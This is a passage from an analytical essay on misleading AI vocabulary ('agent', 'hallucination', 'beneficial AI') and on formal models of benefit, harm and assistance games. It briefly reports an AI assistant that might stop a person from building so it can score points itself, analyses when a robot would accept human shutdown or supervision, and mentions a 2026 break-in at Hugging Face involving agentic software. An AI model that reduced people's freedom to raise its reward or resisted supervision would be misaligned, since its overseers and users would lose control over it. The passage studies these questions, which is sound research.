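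LaCroix and colleagues think AI researchers and companies do something similar with technical terms, which they call "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". The speaker uses a word that has a narrow technical definition, the audience takes it in its richer everyday sense, and the speaker can retreat to the definition when someone objects. For example, an "agent" in everyday speech has goals, deliberates and may be morally responsible. In computer science the word can mean a program that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agentic" product is typically a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Google describes AI agents as having reasoning, planning and enough autonomy "to make decisions, learn, and adapt". A customer who buys the home assistant after reading this may expect something like a competent housekeeper.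 If it leaves her tablets out of the order, the seller can reply that "agent" is just the industry's term for this kind of loop.

Other terms follow the same pattern:

| Term | Technical use | What a lay reader may understand |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | False or invented output | The system perceives things, and sees something that isn't there |
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | Text that a model generates before its final answer | The system thinks the problem through |
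| Introspection | A model's correct report about itself that another model could not produce, even with the first model's training data | The system looks into its own mind |
| Alignment | Training towards a measurable stand-in for what people want | The system shares human values |

The reasoning example is the most persuasive. Jason Wei and colleagues, who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, wrote that they were leaving open whether the network actually reasons. But they put "Elicits Reasoning" in their title, and far more people read a title than a caveat. "Hallucination" fits less well, because it names a fault. A company may prefer the word to "error", but gains little from headlines that its product's hallucinations are getting worse.

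"Agent" has also become a harder case. LaCroix and colleagues accept that the technical use has a long and legitimate history, and object only to switching between the two meanings. They see little new in agentic AI apart from the label and the language model inside the loop. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, however, "a loop that calls other software" is more likely than "agent" to mislead a customer, because it leaves out what such a loop can do.

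Carnap's explication and glosslighting both give an everyday word a technical meaning, but only explication keeps to it. LaCroix and colleagues accept that sciences normally begin with everyday words and sharpen them. A biologist who adopts *piscis*, Carnap's technical replacement for "fish", excludes whales in grant applications as well as in research. Strawson complained that explication changes the subject, and a glosslighter changes it back and forth depending on who is listening.

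### Who answers for a misleading term

Most people who write "hallucination" or "agent" are using the word they learned, so LaCroix and colleagues do not base their argument on bad intentions. They compare glosslighting to a political dogwhistle, a coded phrase that people can repeat without knowing the code. They hold those who introduce a misleading term, and who could have coined a new word, responsible for its foreseeable effects. In their view, anyone who keeps using the term after the misreading has become well known shows "wilful disregard". They do not accept scare quotes or footnotes as an excuse from anyone. Researchers share the responsibility collectively, and companies with the largest audiences bear the most. Journalists bear some too, though they may reasonably assume that a term in academic papers is standard.

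Like the legal standard of negligence, this standard is attractive because nobody has to prove what the speaker was thinking, but it does require evidence about the audience. LaCroix and colleagues consider the misreading "virtually guaranteed", but they rely on general research into people's tendency to see human traits in objects and do not measure how readers understand these words. The standard also applies only to harm that a speaker could have avoided, and a better word is not always available. For example, critics of "hallucination" have proposed "fabrication", which suggests that the machine is lying.

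Their own vocabulary shows how easily this happens. They introduce strategic polysemy as intentional, then extend the term to speakers who sincerely mean only one sense but work in institutions that reward ambiguity. Most readers will still take "strategic" to imply a plan and "gaslight" to imply abuse. They explain in a footnote that gaslighting need not be deliberate, but by their own rule a footnote is not enough.

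### Agency as a status that people confer

LaCroix and colleagues object that "agent" exaggerates what the software is like. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people confer on one another, and sometimes on things, when they hold them to account. On their view, it is a mistake to look for agency inside the software, and two people can disagree about whether the same chatbot is an agent even if neither has missed a fact about its code.

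Timaite and Castelle describe agency along two dimensions, taken from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility covers the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose, and foresee how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the agent, and that it has rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle apply this scheme to six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six include control and purposeful design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any part of accountability, because he expects an agent that has received a favour to return it.

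California's treatment of self-driving cars illustrates what Timaite and Castelle mean by conferring agency. The state has let cars drive themselves within set limits, and it has also withdrawn that permission. Revoking a permit changes what a car may do and who must answer for it, even though the car's software stays the same. Timaite and Castelle suggest testing the agents now on sale by asking whether users would blame them for a failure, trust their explanation of it, or give them a present and expect something in return. The older woman might thank her assistant for the tablets, but she won't expect it to remember her birthday or be hurt if it forgets.

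If agency is a status, companies have a reason to persuade the public to grant it to their AI systems. Timaite and Castelle argue that blame for a failure can then pass from the company to an opaque neural network. The extreme case is "agency washing", in which the law recognises an AI agent as a person and its maker avoids liability by blaming the product. They think such legal recognition is unlikely soon. They also cite legal scholars who believe that the existing rules of vicarious liability, under which one party pays for harm done by another acting on its behalf, could cover an AI agent with no money of its own. Calling an AI system an agent may therefore help a company avoid public blame but weaken the company's position in court.

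The theory explains who has to answer for a machine, but does not help predict what the machine will do. Timaite and Castelle forecast that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". They also compared researchers who test models for deception to diviners, who find the hidden culprit they already assumed was there. But the attack on Hugging Face in 2026 did not depend on anyone granting OpenAI's software the status of an agent. A security engineer needs to know what such software can do, and can test this without deciding whether the software deserves blame.

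### What people reject when they reject "AI"

"Autonomous" and "agent" usually describe a particular product. "AI" is vaguer still, because it can refer to a mathematical method, a model, an app, a field of research, a network of data centres or a machine that nobody has built. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) discusses protests against AI, where posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Each may deserve a protest, but for different reasons and against different people.

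Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protesters who treat all of this as one enemy strengthen the idea that frightens them, which is that AI is a single force acting by itself. The idea also suits the companies. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described a moral panic as one in which public figures exaggerate the threat from some marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix call the panic over AI inverted, because the loudest warnings come from the people who run the leading laboratories, and warning that a product could destroy civilisation also advertises its power. Alarm may bring licensing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Talk of rogue agents at Hugging Face was an instance of sociotechnical blindness, and it made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of the technology.

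Luccioni and LaCroix's best example is a 2026 interview in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, predicted that the world would burn much more fossil fuel over the next four or five years. He also advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive models, while the new data centres mainly serve large language models. Huang's advice depends on calling both "AI". Few listeners would have agreed if he had said that the world should burn more fuel for chatbots because small weather models are useful.

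The claim about protest is less well supported. Luccioni and LaCroix offer a philosophical analysis and do not measure whether demonstrations change how anyone understands AI. Some of their own examples count against the claim. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted the construction of data centres. Data centres are physical buildings in known places, so their opponents knew what they were rejecting, and they slowed the industry down.

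### "Responsible AI" and "beneficial AI" as labels

"Responsible" and "beneficial" are words of praise, so a company gains by applying them to its products even if nobody imagines a humanlike machine. The words may commit it to little, as Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) show in a survey of AI ethics guidelines from the late 2010s. They coded 84 documents, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies, and monitored new ones until April 2019. They found eleven principles, but none appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, beneficence in 41, and freedom and autonomy in 34.

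Jobin and colleagues placed 60 of 84 documents under the heading of responsibility, but the heading also covered accountability, liability and acting with integrity. It therefore spans several of the senses that Hart distinguished, and the documents may agree less than the count suggests. Many of the guidelines used the term "responsible AI", but few defined it. Some recommended settling legal liability in advance, while others stressed the duty to report harm. They differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry were responsible, and on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. The assistant's maker, the pharmacy and the daughter could all endorse responsible AI while each expected one of the others to pay for the broken wrist.

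The documents also rarely defined benefit, and they disagreed about who should receive it, as did the six that Floridi and Cowls compared. Companies tended to mention their customers, and one proposed using customer demand as proof that its AI did good. By that test, the purchase of a second brand of vitamins would count as a benefit to the older woman, even though the assistant makes the purchase for her.

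"Beneficial" began as a description of a research aim. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for AI that is "robust and beneficial". According to the letter, AI researchers had concentrated on techniques that were neutral with respect to purpose, and they should now also try to maximise the benefit to society. The institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains the phrase as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This doesn't specify who "we" are, so it could cover an assistant that sells people vitamins they don't need, because its maker wants it to.

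Two years later, participants at the institute's conference in Asilomar, California, wrote the 23 principles published as the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The first principle sets the goal of research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Conn (2017), in *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describes this principle as the source of all the others. The second raises the question of how to make systems "highly robust, so that they do what we want", so obedience now explains only "robust", not "beneficial". This is an improvement, because a system can obey its owner and harm everyone else. But the first principle does not specify who should benefit. A resolution in California's legislature, reproduced by LegiScan, then repeated its wording.

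Company documents also took up the theme of benefit, and Jobin and colleagues' collection includes OpenAI's charter and Google's principles. Luccioni and LaCroix report that heads of AI companies have more recently promised an age of abundance, cures for all diseases and "better everything". These executives present benefit as a result that more powerful AI will bring, whereas in 2015 it was something that researchers had to work out how to achieve.

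### When vagueness is useful

The 2015 letter also shows that a vague word can help people who disagree support the same request. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) describes the first seventy or so signatories, who included the founders of DeepMind, a research director at Microsoft, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warn that AI could destroy humanity. The full list now has more than 11,000 names, including Jensen Huang, Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed that fear, and Steve Omohundro, who imagined the murderous chess robot. These people could hardly have agreed on a definition of "beneficial". They didn't need one, because the letter asked only for research to begin, in fields from economics to computer security, and part of that research would be to find out what benefit requires.

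Lawmakers sometimes have good reason to be vague. Luccioni and LaCroix note that many legal texts define AI loosely so that they will still apply when the technology changes. A United States executive order instead set an exact threshold, requiring reports only on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Luccioni and LaCroix think this threshold was out of date almost as soon as the order took effect. But vagueness can also contribute to a bill's failure. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have governed "high-impact systems" and left later regulations to define them. Legal scholars objected because nobody could tell what the act would cover, and it never passed.

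The effect of a vague word depends on how much people commit themselves to when they accept it and on who interprets it afterwards. The signatories of the letter risked little. A company that promises beneficial AI is asking for customers' money and trust, and it usually decides for itself whether it has kept the promise. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* makes this objection to Asilomar, arguing that the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities reasonably. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines also left it unclear who should enforce them, or which principle should prevail in a conflict. However, they did not want uniform rules to erase moral and cultural differences, and a loose principle leaves room for those. A mother and daughter can sensibly agree that the assistant should benefit the mother and leave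 any argument about vitamins until the question comes up, but their agreement is worth much less if the seller decides whether the vitamins benefit her.

### Telling strategy from habit

It is hard to prove that anyone uses a vague word on purpose, because a marketing director who chose "agent" for its glamour and an engineer who picked it up from a textbook may write identical sentences. The history of a term does not settle the matter either. LaCroix and colleagues trace "hallucination" back to a 1982 work on text processing, which used it for complete misreadings that a program produced without warning and described these as a serious weakness. The word was therefore unlikely to have been chosen to promote the technology, but its origin does not show why a company uses it today.

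LaCroix and colleagues cite research by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, and suggested that companies might benefit from marketing to them. This gives companies a motive to keep customers confused with vague terms, but does not show that they do so. Organisations without a product to sell also use the same labels. In Jobin and colleagues' list, "responsible AI" appears in titles from the consultancies Accenture and PricewaterhouseCoopers, but also from the Université de Montréal and a group called Women Leading in AI.

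Better evidence would come from comparing how a speaker describes the same product to different audiences. A company that advertises an autonomous agent but tells regulators that it sells a simple tool is probably not confused about the difference. Errors that consistently favour the speaker would also suggest strategy, since careless writers should sometimes make their products sound worse than they are. The response to a correction is evidence too. SAE International dropped "autonomous" once it saw how people misused the word, as one would expect if the earlier usage had been only a habit. A company that keeps a misleading name may be acting strategically, or may just not want to pay for new packaging, so internal documents would be the most direct evidence.

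Anyone who claims that a company uses vague terms strategically should be able to describe how it would act otherwise. Luccioni and LaCroix treat both promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe as promotion, and a company that called its product harmless would presumably be promoting it too. Testing their theory requires a statement that a self-interested company would avoid, such as a plain description that reduces its sales. Suppose the assistant's maker tested the names "ordering software" and "autonomous care agent", and more customers paid for the product under the second name. If the company chose "ordering software" anyway because customers understood it better, that would count against the theory. If it chose "autonomous care agent" but told its insurer that the product only matches names on a list, habit would be a poor explanation for its choice of name.

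## Formal definitions of benefit

Companies that call their assistants beneficial rarely say what would prove the claim wrong. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) proposes conditions that customers, regulators or a company's own engineers could hold the company to. Its model builds on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge well-being by what a person is actually able to do and be.

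### What a person is able to do

The model starts with three kinds of fact about a person. Her resources, x, are the goods, money and information she can obtain, including an AI system if she can buy one. Her characteristics, c, are the abilities she uses to turn resources into a way of living, such as good eyesight or knowing how to read. The social conditions, s, include roads, libraries, shops and customs. Two people with the same resources can have very different lives open to them. For example, a house with stairs is a safe home for someone with strong legs but not for someone whose legs are failing.

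Functionings are the things a person does or is, such as reading or being well fed. London and Heidari write a whole way of living as a list of functionings, b, and the way she uses what she has as f:

b = f(x; s, c)

She can choose among the resources within her reach and among ways of using them. Her characteristics and her society are fixed when she chooses, though both may change over the years. Her freedom is Q, the set of all the lists she could reach.

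Some of the lives in Q may be so bad that nobody should have to settle for them. Nussbaum lists ten basic capabilities, among them life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. London and Heidari set a minimum for each one, and Q\* contains only the ways of living that meet every minimum. The minimums are the same for rich and poor and in every society, but they allow for profound disability.

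Q\* covers what everyone is entitled to, whatever they want. For a person's own goals, London and Heidari use a valuation, v, which scores each way of living separately on each goal and gives no overall score. One way of living is better than another only if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The maximal life plans, M, are the members of Q for which Q contains no better alternative.

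The scores in v reflect the person's informed, considered values. London and Heidari write passing preferences as u, and they regard making a momentous choice by u against v as a breakdown of agency. M usually lies inside Q\*, because most people's plans depend on things like health and safety, but it doesn't have to. For example, a person with every opportunity to rest may find her greatest fulfilment in working too hard.

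### Permissible and beneficial changes

London and Heidari count anything that changes a person's resources, characteristics or social conditions as an interaction with her, even if she has never used the AI system behind it. They give two necessary conditions for an interaction to be morally permissible:

1. If Q\* had any members before the interaction, it still has at least one afterwards.
2. For every plan in the old M, the new Q contains something at least as good on every one of her goals.

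Condition 1 is weak because it lets someone remove almost all of a person's options as long as one adequate life remains. Condition 2 better protects what she cares about.

Benefit requires an improvement, meaning that every old option has a counterpart at least as good and at least one has a better counterpart. A weak benefit improves Q, judged by passing preferences. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that plays music on a spoken command, which is convenient but changes few people's lives. Meaningful benefit, which they also call assistance, improves Q\*, judged by access to the basic capabilities, or M, judged by the person's considered goals. Software that plans the delivery of aid after an earthquake, for example, may improve Q\*.

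Suppose the older woman cares about family contact and independence, and we score each from 0 to 3, in that order. Without the assistant, she can either move in with her daughter, who would do all the shopping (3,1), or stay in her flat and shop for herself (1,3). Both options are above all the minimums and neither beats the other, so both are in M. The assistant adds a third option, in which she lives with her daughter but orders her own food and medicine (3,2). This beats (3,1), and (1,3) is still available, so she benefits meaningfully.

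Now suppose the local shop closes because so many of her neighbours also order through assistants, and she can no longer manage alone in the flat. She has gained the option (3,2) but lost (1,3). The new option is worse than the lost one for independence, so Condition 2 fails and the change is impermissible. A company that added up the two scores would count this as an improvement, because the best total available to her has risen from 4 to 5.

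London and Heidari's formulas don't always match their explanations. They say that an assistant advances a life plan if it introduces a new way of living it and takes nothing away. If the assistant instead added (2,2), a compromise with some family visits and some help, that would be a new maximal plan. But (2,2) beats neither (3,1) nor (1,3), so by the formula she gains nothing. The formula for basic capabilities is also too strict. London and Heidari think the most important benefits lift someone above a minimum she could not reach before, but in that case Q\* was empty, so there was no old option to improve on, as the formula requires. The formula for weak benefit is too loose, since it holds even when nothing changes, provided she already had two options and preferred one of them. Requiring a new option that no old option equals or beats would fix all three problems.

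### Paternalism, exploitation and other failures

Interfering with someone's choice can occasionally help them. London and Heidari borrow the example of a man who is so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and his friend drags him off. They consider such paternalism justified under four conditions: the friend knows what the man would choose given his considered values, the man does not know some relevant fact, there is no way to tell him in time, and the intervention harms him less than the mistake would. Software that blocks calls from scammers could qualify if the user installed it herself when she was calmer. London and Heidari still advise against building paternalistic machines in general, because a machine's estimate of someone's values is likely to be wrong.

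They describe five ways in which an interaction can go wrong:

| Failure | What happens | An example with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Someone restricts her choices for her own good, without meeting the four conditions | The daughter has the device report her mother's movements, though her mother values privacy above safety |
| Coercion | Someone uses force, or threatens to make her worse off without any right to | The daughter threatens to lock her out of her bank account unless she accepts the device |
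| Deception | Someone controls her information so that she chooses what he prefers | The company hides how much the device records |
| Exploitation | Someone steers her for another party's material gain | The assistant favours whichever shop pays the highest commission |
| Domination | Someone has enough power to get the choice he wants, whatever her goals | One company decides what political news she hears, and so how she votes |

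These interactions usually violate Condition 2, and the worst also violate Condition 1. The model covers deception because information counts as a resource, so an option the company has hidden from her is not really available.

Exploitation is a harder case. The company might offer a delivery service that improves the woman's life slightly and charge a price that captures nearly all of the gain. If she knows the terms and accepts, she has lost no option and gained a better one, so she appears to benefit meaningfully from being exploited. London and Heidari answer that affiliation, one of the ten basic capabilities, includes being treated as an equal, so unfair terms push her below the minimum level of affiliation. This gives the result they want, but setting that minimum still requires a separate theory of fairness.

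### Benefit as the satisfaction of preferences

Many computer scientists use a simpler definition: a machine is beneficial to the extent that people can expect it to satisfy their preferences. One of them, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, wants machines that are "provably beneficial" in this sense. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises his approach in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

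*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) expresses these ideas mathematically, as what researchers now call an assistance game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works out what goal would explain her behaviour. The paper identifies two flaws in this technique. A robot that copies the goal of a person getting coffee might try to get coffee for itself. The technique also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, whereas someone who wanted a robot to learn would slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

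The game has two players, a human and a robot, and works as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Both players know how likely each θ was, but only the human sees the actual value.
2. In each round both players see the current state and choose an action, and each then sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, R, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
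4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions, and the next round begins.

The players, a human and a robot, try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Because the robot's reward is the human's reward, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot to learn, even though no one programs teaching or learning as a goal.

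Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove three main results. The first is that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot observe the full state. This problem has one hidden state for each combination of world state and θ, so a game with 1,000 world states and 20 possible values of θ has 20,000 hidden states. It is far easier to solve than the general problem of two players with private information. The result also implies that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current world state and its beliefs about θ.

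The other two results concern an apprenticeship, in which the robot first learns and then works alone. Once alone, the robot does best to act as if θ were the average of the values that remain possible. The other result is that a human who demonstrates a task by doing it as well as possible may teach the robot badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a game in which the human makes two items of stationery, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

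If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects an ordinary expert concludes only that θ is below 0.5, so it uses the average, 0.25, as its estimate and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly.

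These proofs make the strong assumptions that the human knows her own θ, that it never changes, and that the reward function captures everything that matters to her. The best pair of strategies also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly before she learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people. They close by hoping for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", but none of the three theorems proves that a robot will converge. Even in the stationery game, the robot knows only a range for θ when it starts work. "Provably beneficial" is therefore more an aim than a result, and any proof would apply only to people who resemble the human in the model.

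Later researchers used assistance games to study when a robot would let people switch it off. Benavoli and colleagues describe a version in which the robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the human stop it. Suppose the assistant thinks an order is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the woman. Ordering without asking has an expected value of 1. If it asks and she always judges correctly, the expected value is 2, because she stops the bad orders. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value of asking is 2 − 3e, so the assistant should ask only if she errs less than a third of the time. A machine that is sure of what she wants gains nothing by asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people are fallible, a robot will remain under their supervision only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about their preferences.

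### One scale or several

In an assistance game, R is a single number, so family contact and independence have to be measured on the same scale. London and Heidari object that this assumes every part of a life has a place on one scale, and that there is nothing wrong in principle with trading any part for any other. They cite a Kantian view on which some of a person's interests have no exchange value, so treating them as tradable fails to respect her. Their v can describe a person whether or not her values fit on a single scale.

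Part of this disagreement disappears if the machine is uncertain how the woman weighs family contact against independence. Suppose her reward is θ times family contact plus (1 − θ) times independence, every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the woman, who knows her θ, chooses for herself. Her expected reward is 2.5 when (3,1) and (1,3) are available, and about 2.67 when (3,2) is added. If the shop then closes and she loses (1,3), it falls back to 2.5. The rise in her best total from 4 to 5 assumed that both goals mattered equally. Without that assumption, gaining (3,2) and losing (1,3) leaves her no better off on average, and worse off if θ is below one third.

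On London and Heidari's account, though, there may be no θ to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the same criticism of assistance games, which assume that a person has a utility function and leave the machine uncertain only about which one. The paper adds that learning from behaviour treats what people do as if it were what they ought to get, and that conclusions from past behaviour may no longer hold once the machine has changed people's surroundings.

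A defender of the single scale can reply that a machine must still choose. London and Heidari concede that v doesn't determine a best option. This causes no trouble in their model, because the person chooses and the machine only affects which options she has. But people buy an assistant so that they don't have to make every decision. If the assistant can afford either a taxi to the daughter's house or a handrail for the flat this month, it will buy one of them. Someone who watched it for a year could estimate how much independence it gives up for a visit, even if nobody had written that trade-off down.

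A machine without a scale can also leave her worse off. Suppose it accepts any change that improves at least one of her goals. It could move her from (3,1) to (1,3), which gives her more independence, and later from (1,3) to (2,1), which gives her more family contact. She would end up with less family contact than she started with and no more independence. The machine could avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has given up, or by asking her whenever each option is better on one goal. If it asks, she keeps control but saves less effort.

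The single scale also causes a practical problem. Benavoli and colleagues show that the machine will classify a person as irrational if she is forced to choose between incomparable options. She may pick the visit in March and the handrail in April, and the machine will treat the reversal as an error. The more errors it predicts, the weaker its incentive to consult her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that machines should allow for incomplete preferences. Companies usually train chatbots on choices between two answers, and the people choosing often have no way to say that neither is better.

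The reply therefore shows that an assistant needs some rule for acting when her goals conflict, but not that the rule measures her good. An assistant could choose between the taxi and the handrail by flipping a coin, without learning anything about how much she values each.

### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10<sup>400</sup> goals. In this game, a person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, following a plan the assistant cannot see. With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next move, and used the predictions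 to search for a good action.

Working with a simulated person, this assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare it with an assistant trained fully on human ratings, the way companies train most chatbots, because that method doesn't transfer easily to the game.

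The result depends on a good model of the person. Models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players badly, and the best assistants came from a model that combined planning with imitation of five players over 18 sessions. Benefit is also unusually simple in this game, since a correctly placed block earns a point and a misplaced block loses one. Even so, when Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, they warned that it might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. In London and Heidari's terms, it would raise its score by reducing the person's freedom.

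Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, come closer to a proof of benefit. In their model, a human and an assistant interact over many rounds, and the human's preferences may change between rounds, though not in response to what the assistant does. In each round, she sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action and responds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the total reward with what the best pair of fixed strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved. There are too many pairs to check one by one, since ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player already give 10<sup>20</sup>.

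Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give practical learning methods under which the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that best result. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall from that 63% after T rounds is 1/T^(1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. If the human and assistant share a code at the start, the shortfall is 1/√T, which is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share than 1 − 1/e unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

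This guarantee covers only 63% of the best result, and the human has to follow her half of the method. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, but no such measurement is available in the woman's home. She could rate each week's shopping, but the company would need a reason to believe her ratings measure how well her life is going.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves the full game exactly for cases where a single step can settle everything the robot is uncertain about, such as when one question reveals which pharmacy the woman prefers. The paper also notes a known worry that robots that treat every human action as a deliberate hint may go wrong when people aren't trying to teach them anything. If the woman skips her usual biscuits because she can't reach the cupboard, such a robot might stop buying them.

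### Why harm is not just negative benefit

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) shows that two treatments can have equal survival rates but differ in the harm they do, a difference that is lost if harm is defined as negative benefit on a single scale. In its example, half of the people with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Doctors prefer Treatment 1 because everyone who dies after it would have died without it, whereas half of those whom Treatment 2 kills would have lived.

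Richens and colleagues therefore compare what happened to each person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as giving no treatment. If she would have been better off under the default, the difference is harm, and if worse off, the difference is benefit. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so they calculate the missing one from a structural causal model, a set of equations for what would happen under each action. They prove that the expected gain in utility over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the two treatments compare as follows:

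| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Gain over no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both treatments have the same expected utility, so a machine that maximises it could choose either. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ measures how strongly one wants to avoid causing harm. When λ is 1, Treatment 1 still scores 0.8, but Treatment 2 drops to 0.7. They don't derive the right value of λ mathematically, so somebody has to choose it.

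The default matters just as much. Suppose the assistant drops the blood-pressure tablets from an order and the woman collapses. If the default is the old arrangement, in which her daughter bought the tablets, the assistant harmed her. But if the default is that nobody buys them, she would have collapsed anyway, and the assistant merely failed to benefit her.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm relative to a default level of utility, which they allow to vary with the situation. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes her outcome to be worse than that default. In one of their cases, a patient dies because an AI system missed a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the hospital compares the death with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, while the family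 compares it with a human diagnosis. Beckers and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition shows where the two sides disagree.

Beckers and colleagues also use a more elaborate account of causation than a simple "what if". Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died either way, so comparing outcomes alone would show no harm, yet the drone plainly harmed them. Beckers and colleagues ask whether the bombing, rather than some alternative, caused the outcome, and they may hold other facts fixed, such as the fact that the rebels never attacked. Richens and colleagues handle complicated cases with a separate measure that follows the path from action to outcome.

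The choice of alternative can be contentious too. In another case, a self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. Its designers allow ten seconds for a driver to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence rather than alerting its passenger, Bob, and he is injured. His injuries would have been far worse if the car had done nothing. But Bob claims that he could have swerved to safety if it had alerted him, and if that is true, the car's choice of the fence over an alert caused his injury. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), extends the definition to measure how much harm occurred.

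Condition 2 is stricter than either of these definitions because it forbids the loss of a maximal plan no matter what the woman gains elsewhere. With Richens and colleagues' λ, a large enough benefit can always make up for a harm.

### From one person to humanity

All of these definitions concern benefit or harm to one person at a time, whereas mission statements promise to benefit humanity. London and Heidari suggest that one could assess a mass-market product by the common or average life plans of its users. They warn that a product assessed this way might help many already privileged people at the expense of neglected people, and they defer to a theory of justice on how to rank competing claims.

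Suppose two women each have a well-being of 5, and the company can build only one of two versions of the assistant. Version A would leave them at 9 and 4, and Version B at 6 and 6. A has the higher total, 13 against 12, but B is better for whoever ends up worse off. Adding the scores assumes that both women's well-being is measured in the same unit. If we multiply the second woman's scores by three, she ranks her options as before, but B now has the higher total, 24 against 21. We cannot tell from her behaviour which unit is right, because she would make the same choices under both.

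Requiring that nobody lose would avoid the need to add up different people's gains and losses. London and Heidari's conditions apply to everyone whom a system meaningfully affects. On a strict reading, if a village shop closes and one customer loses a maximal plan as a result, the interaction with her is impermissible, however much the other villagers gain. Few widely used products could pass that test, and many vaccines, railways and laws would also fail it.

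Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several people with competing goals to future work. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) studies one robot assisting several humans, and reports that an impossibility theorem applies to the most general form of this problem. People who know that a machine is combining their preferences also have a reason to misrepresent them. If the assistant serves both the mother and the daughter, and gives more weight to whoever seems to care more, the daughter can get her way by overstating how much she worries.

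Humanity also includes people who will never use the product and, on some readings, people who are not yet born. Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences, but a machine cannot observe the behaviour of future generations. Their Q and v will depend partly on what people build now, so someone living today has to decide what counts as a benefit to them and how much it should weigh against the woman's groceries.

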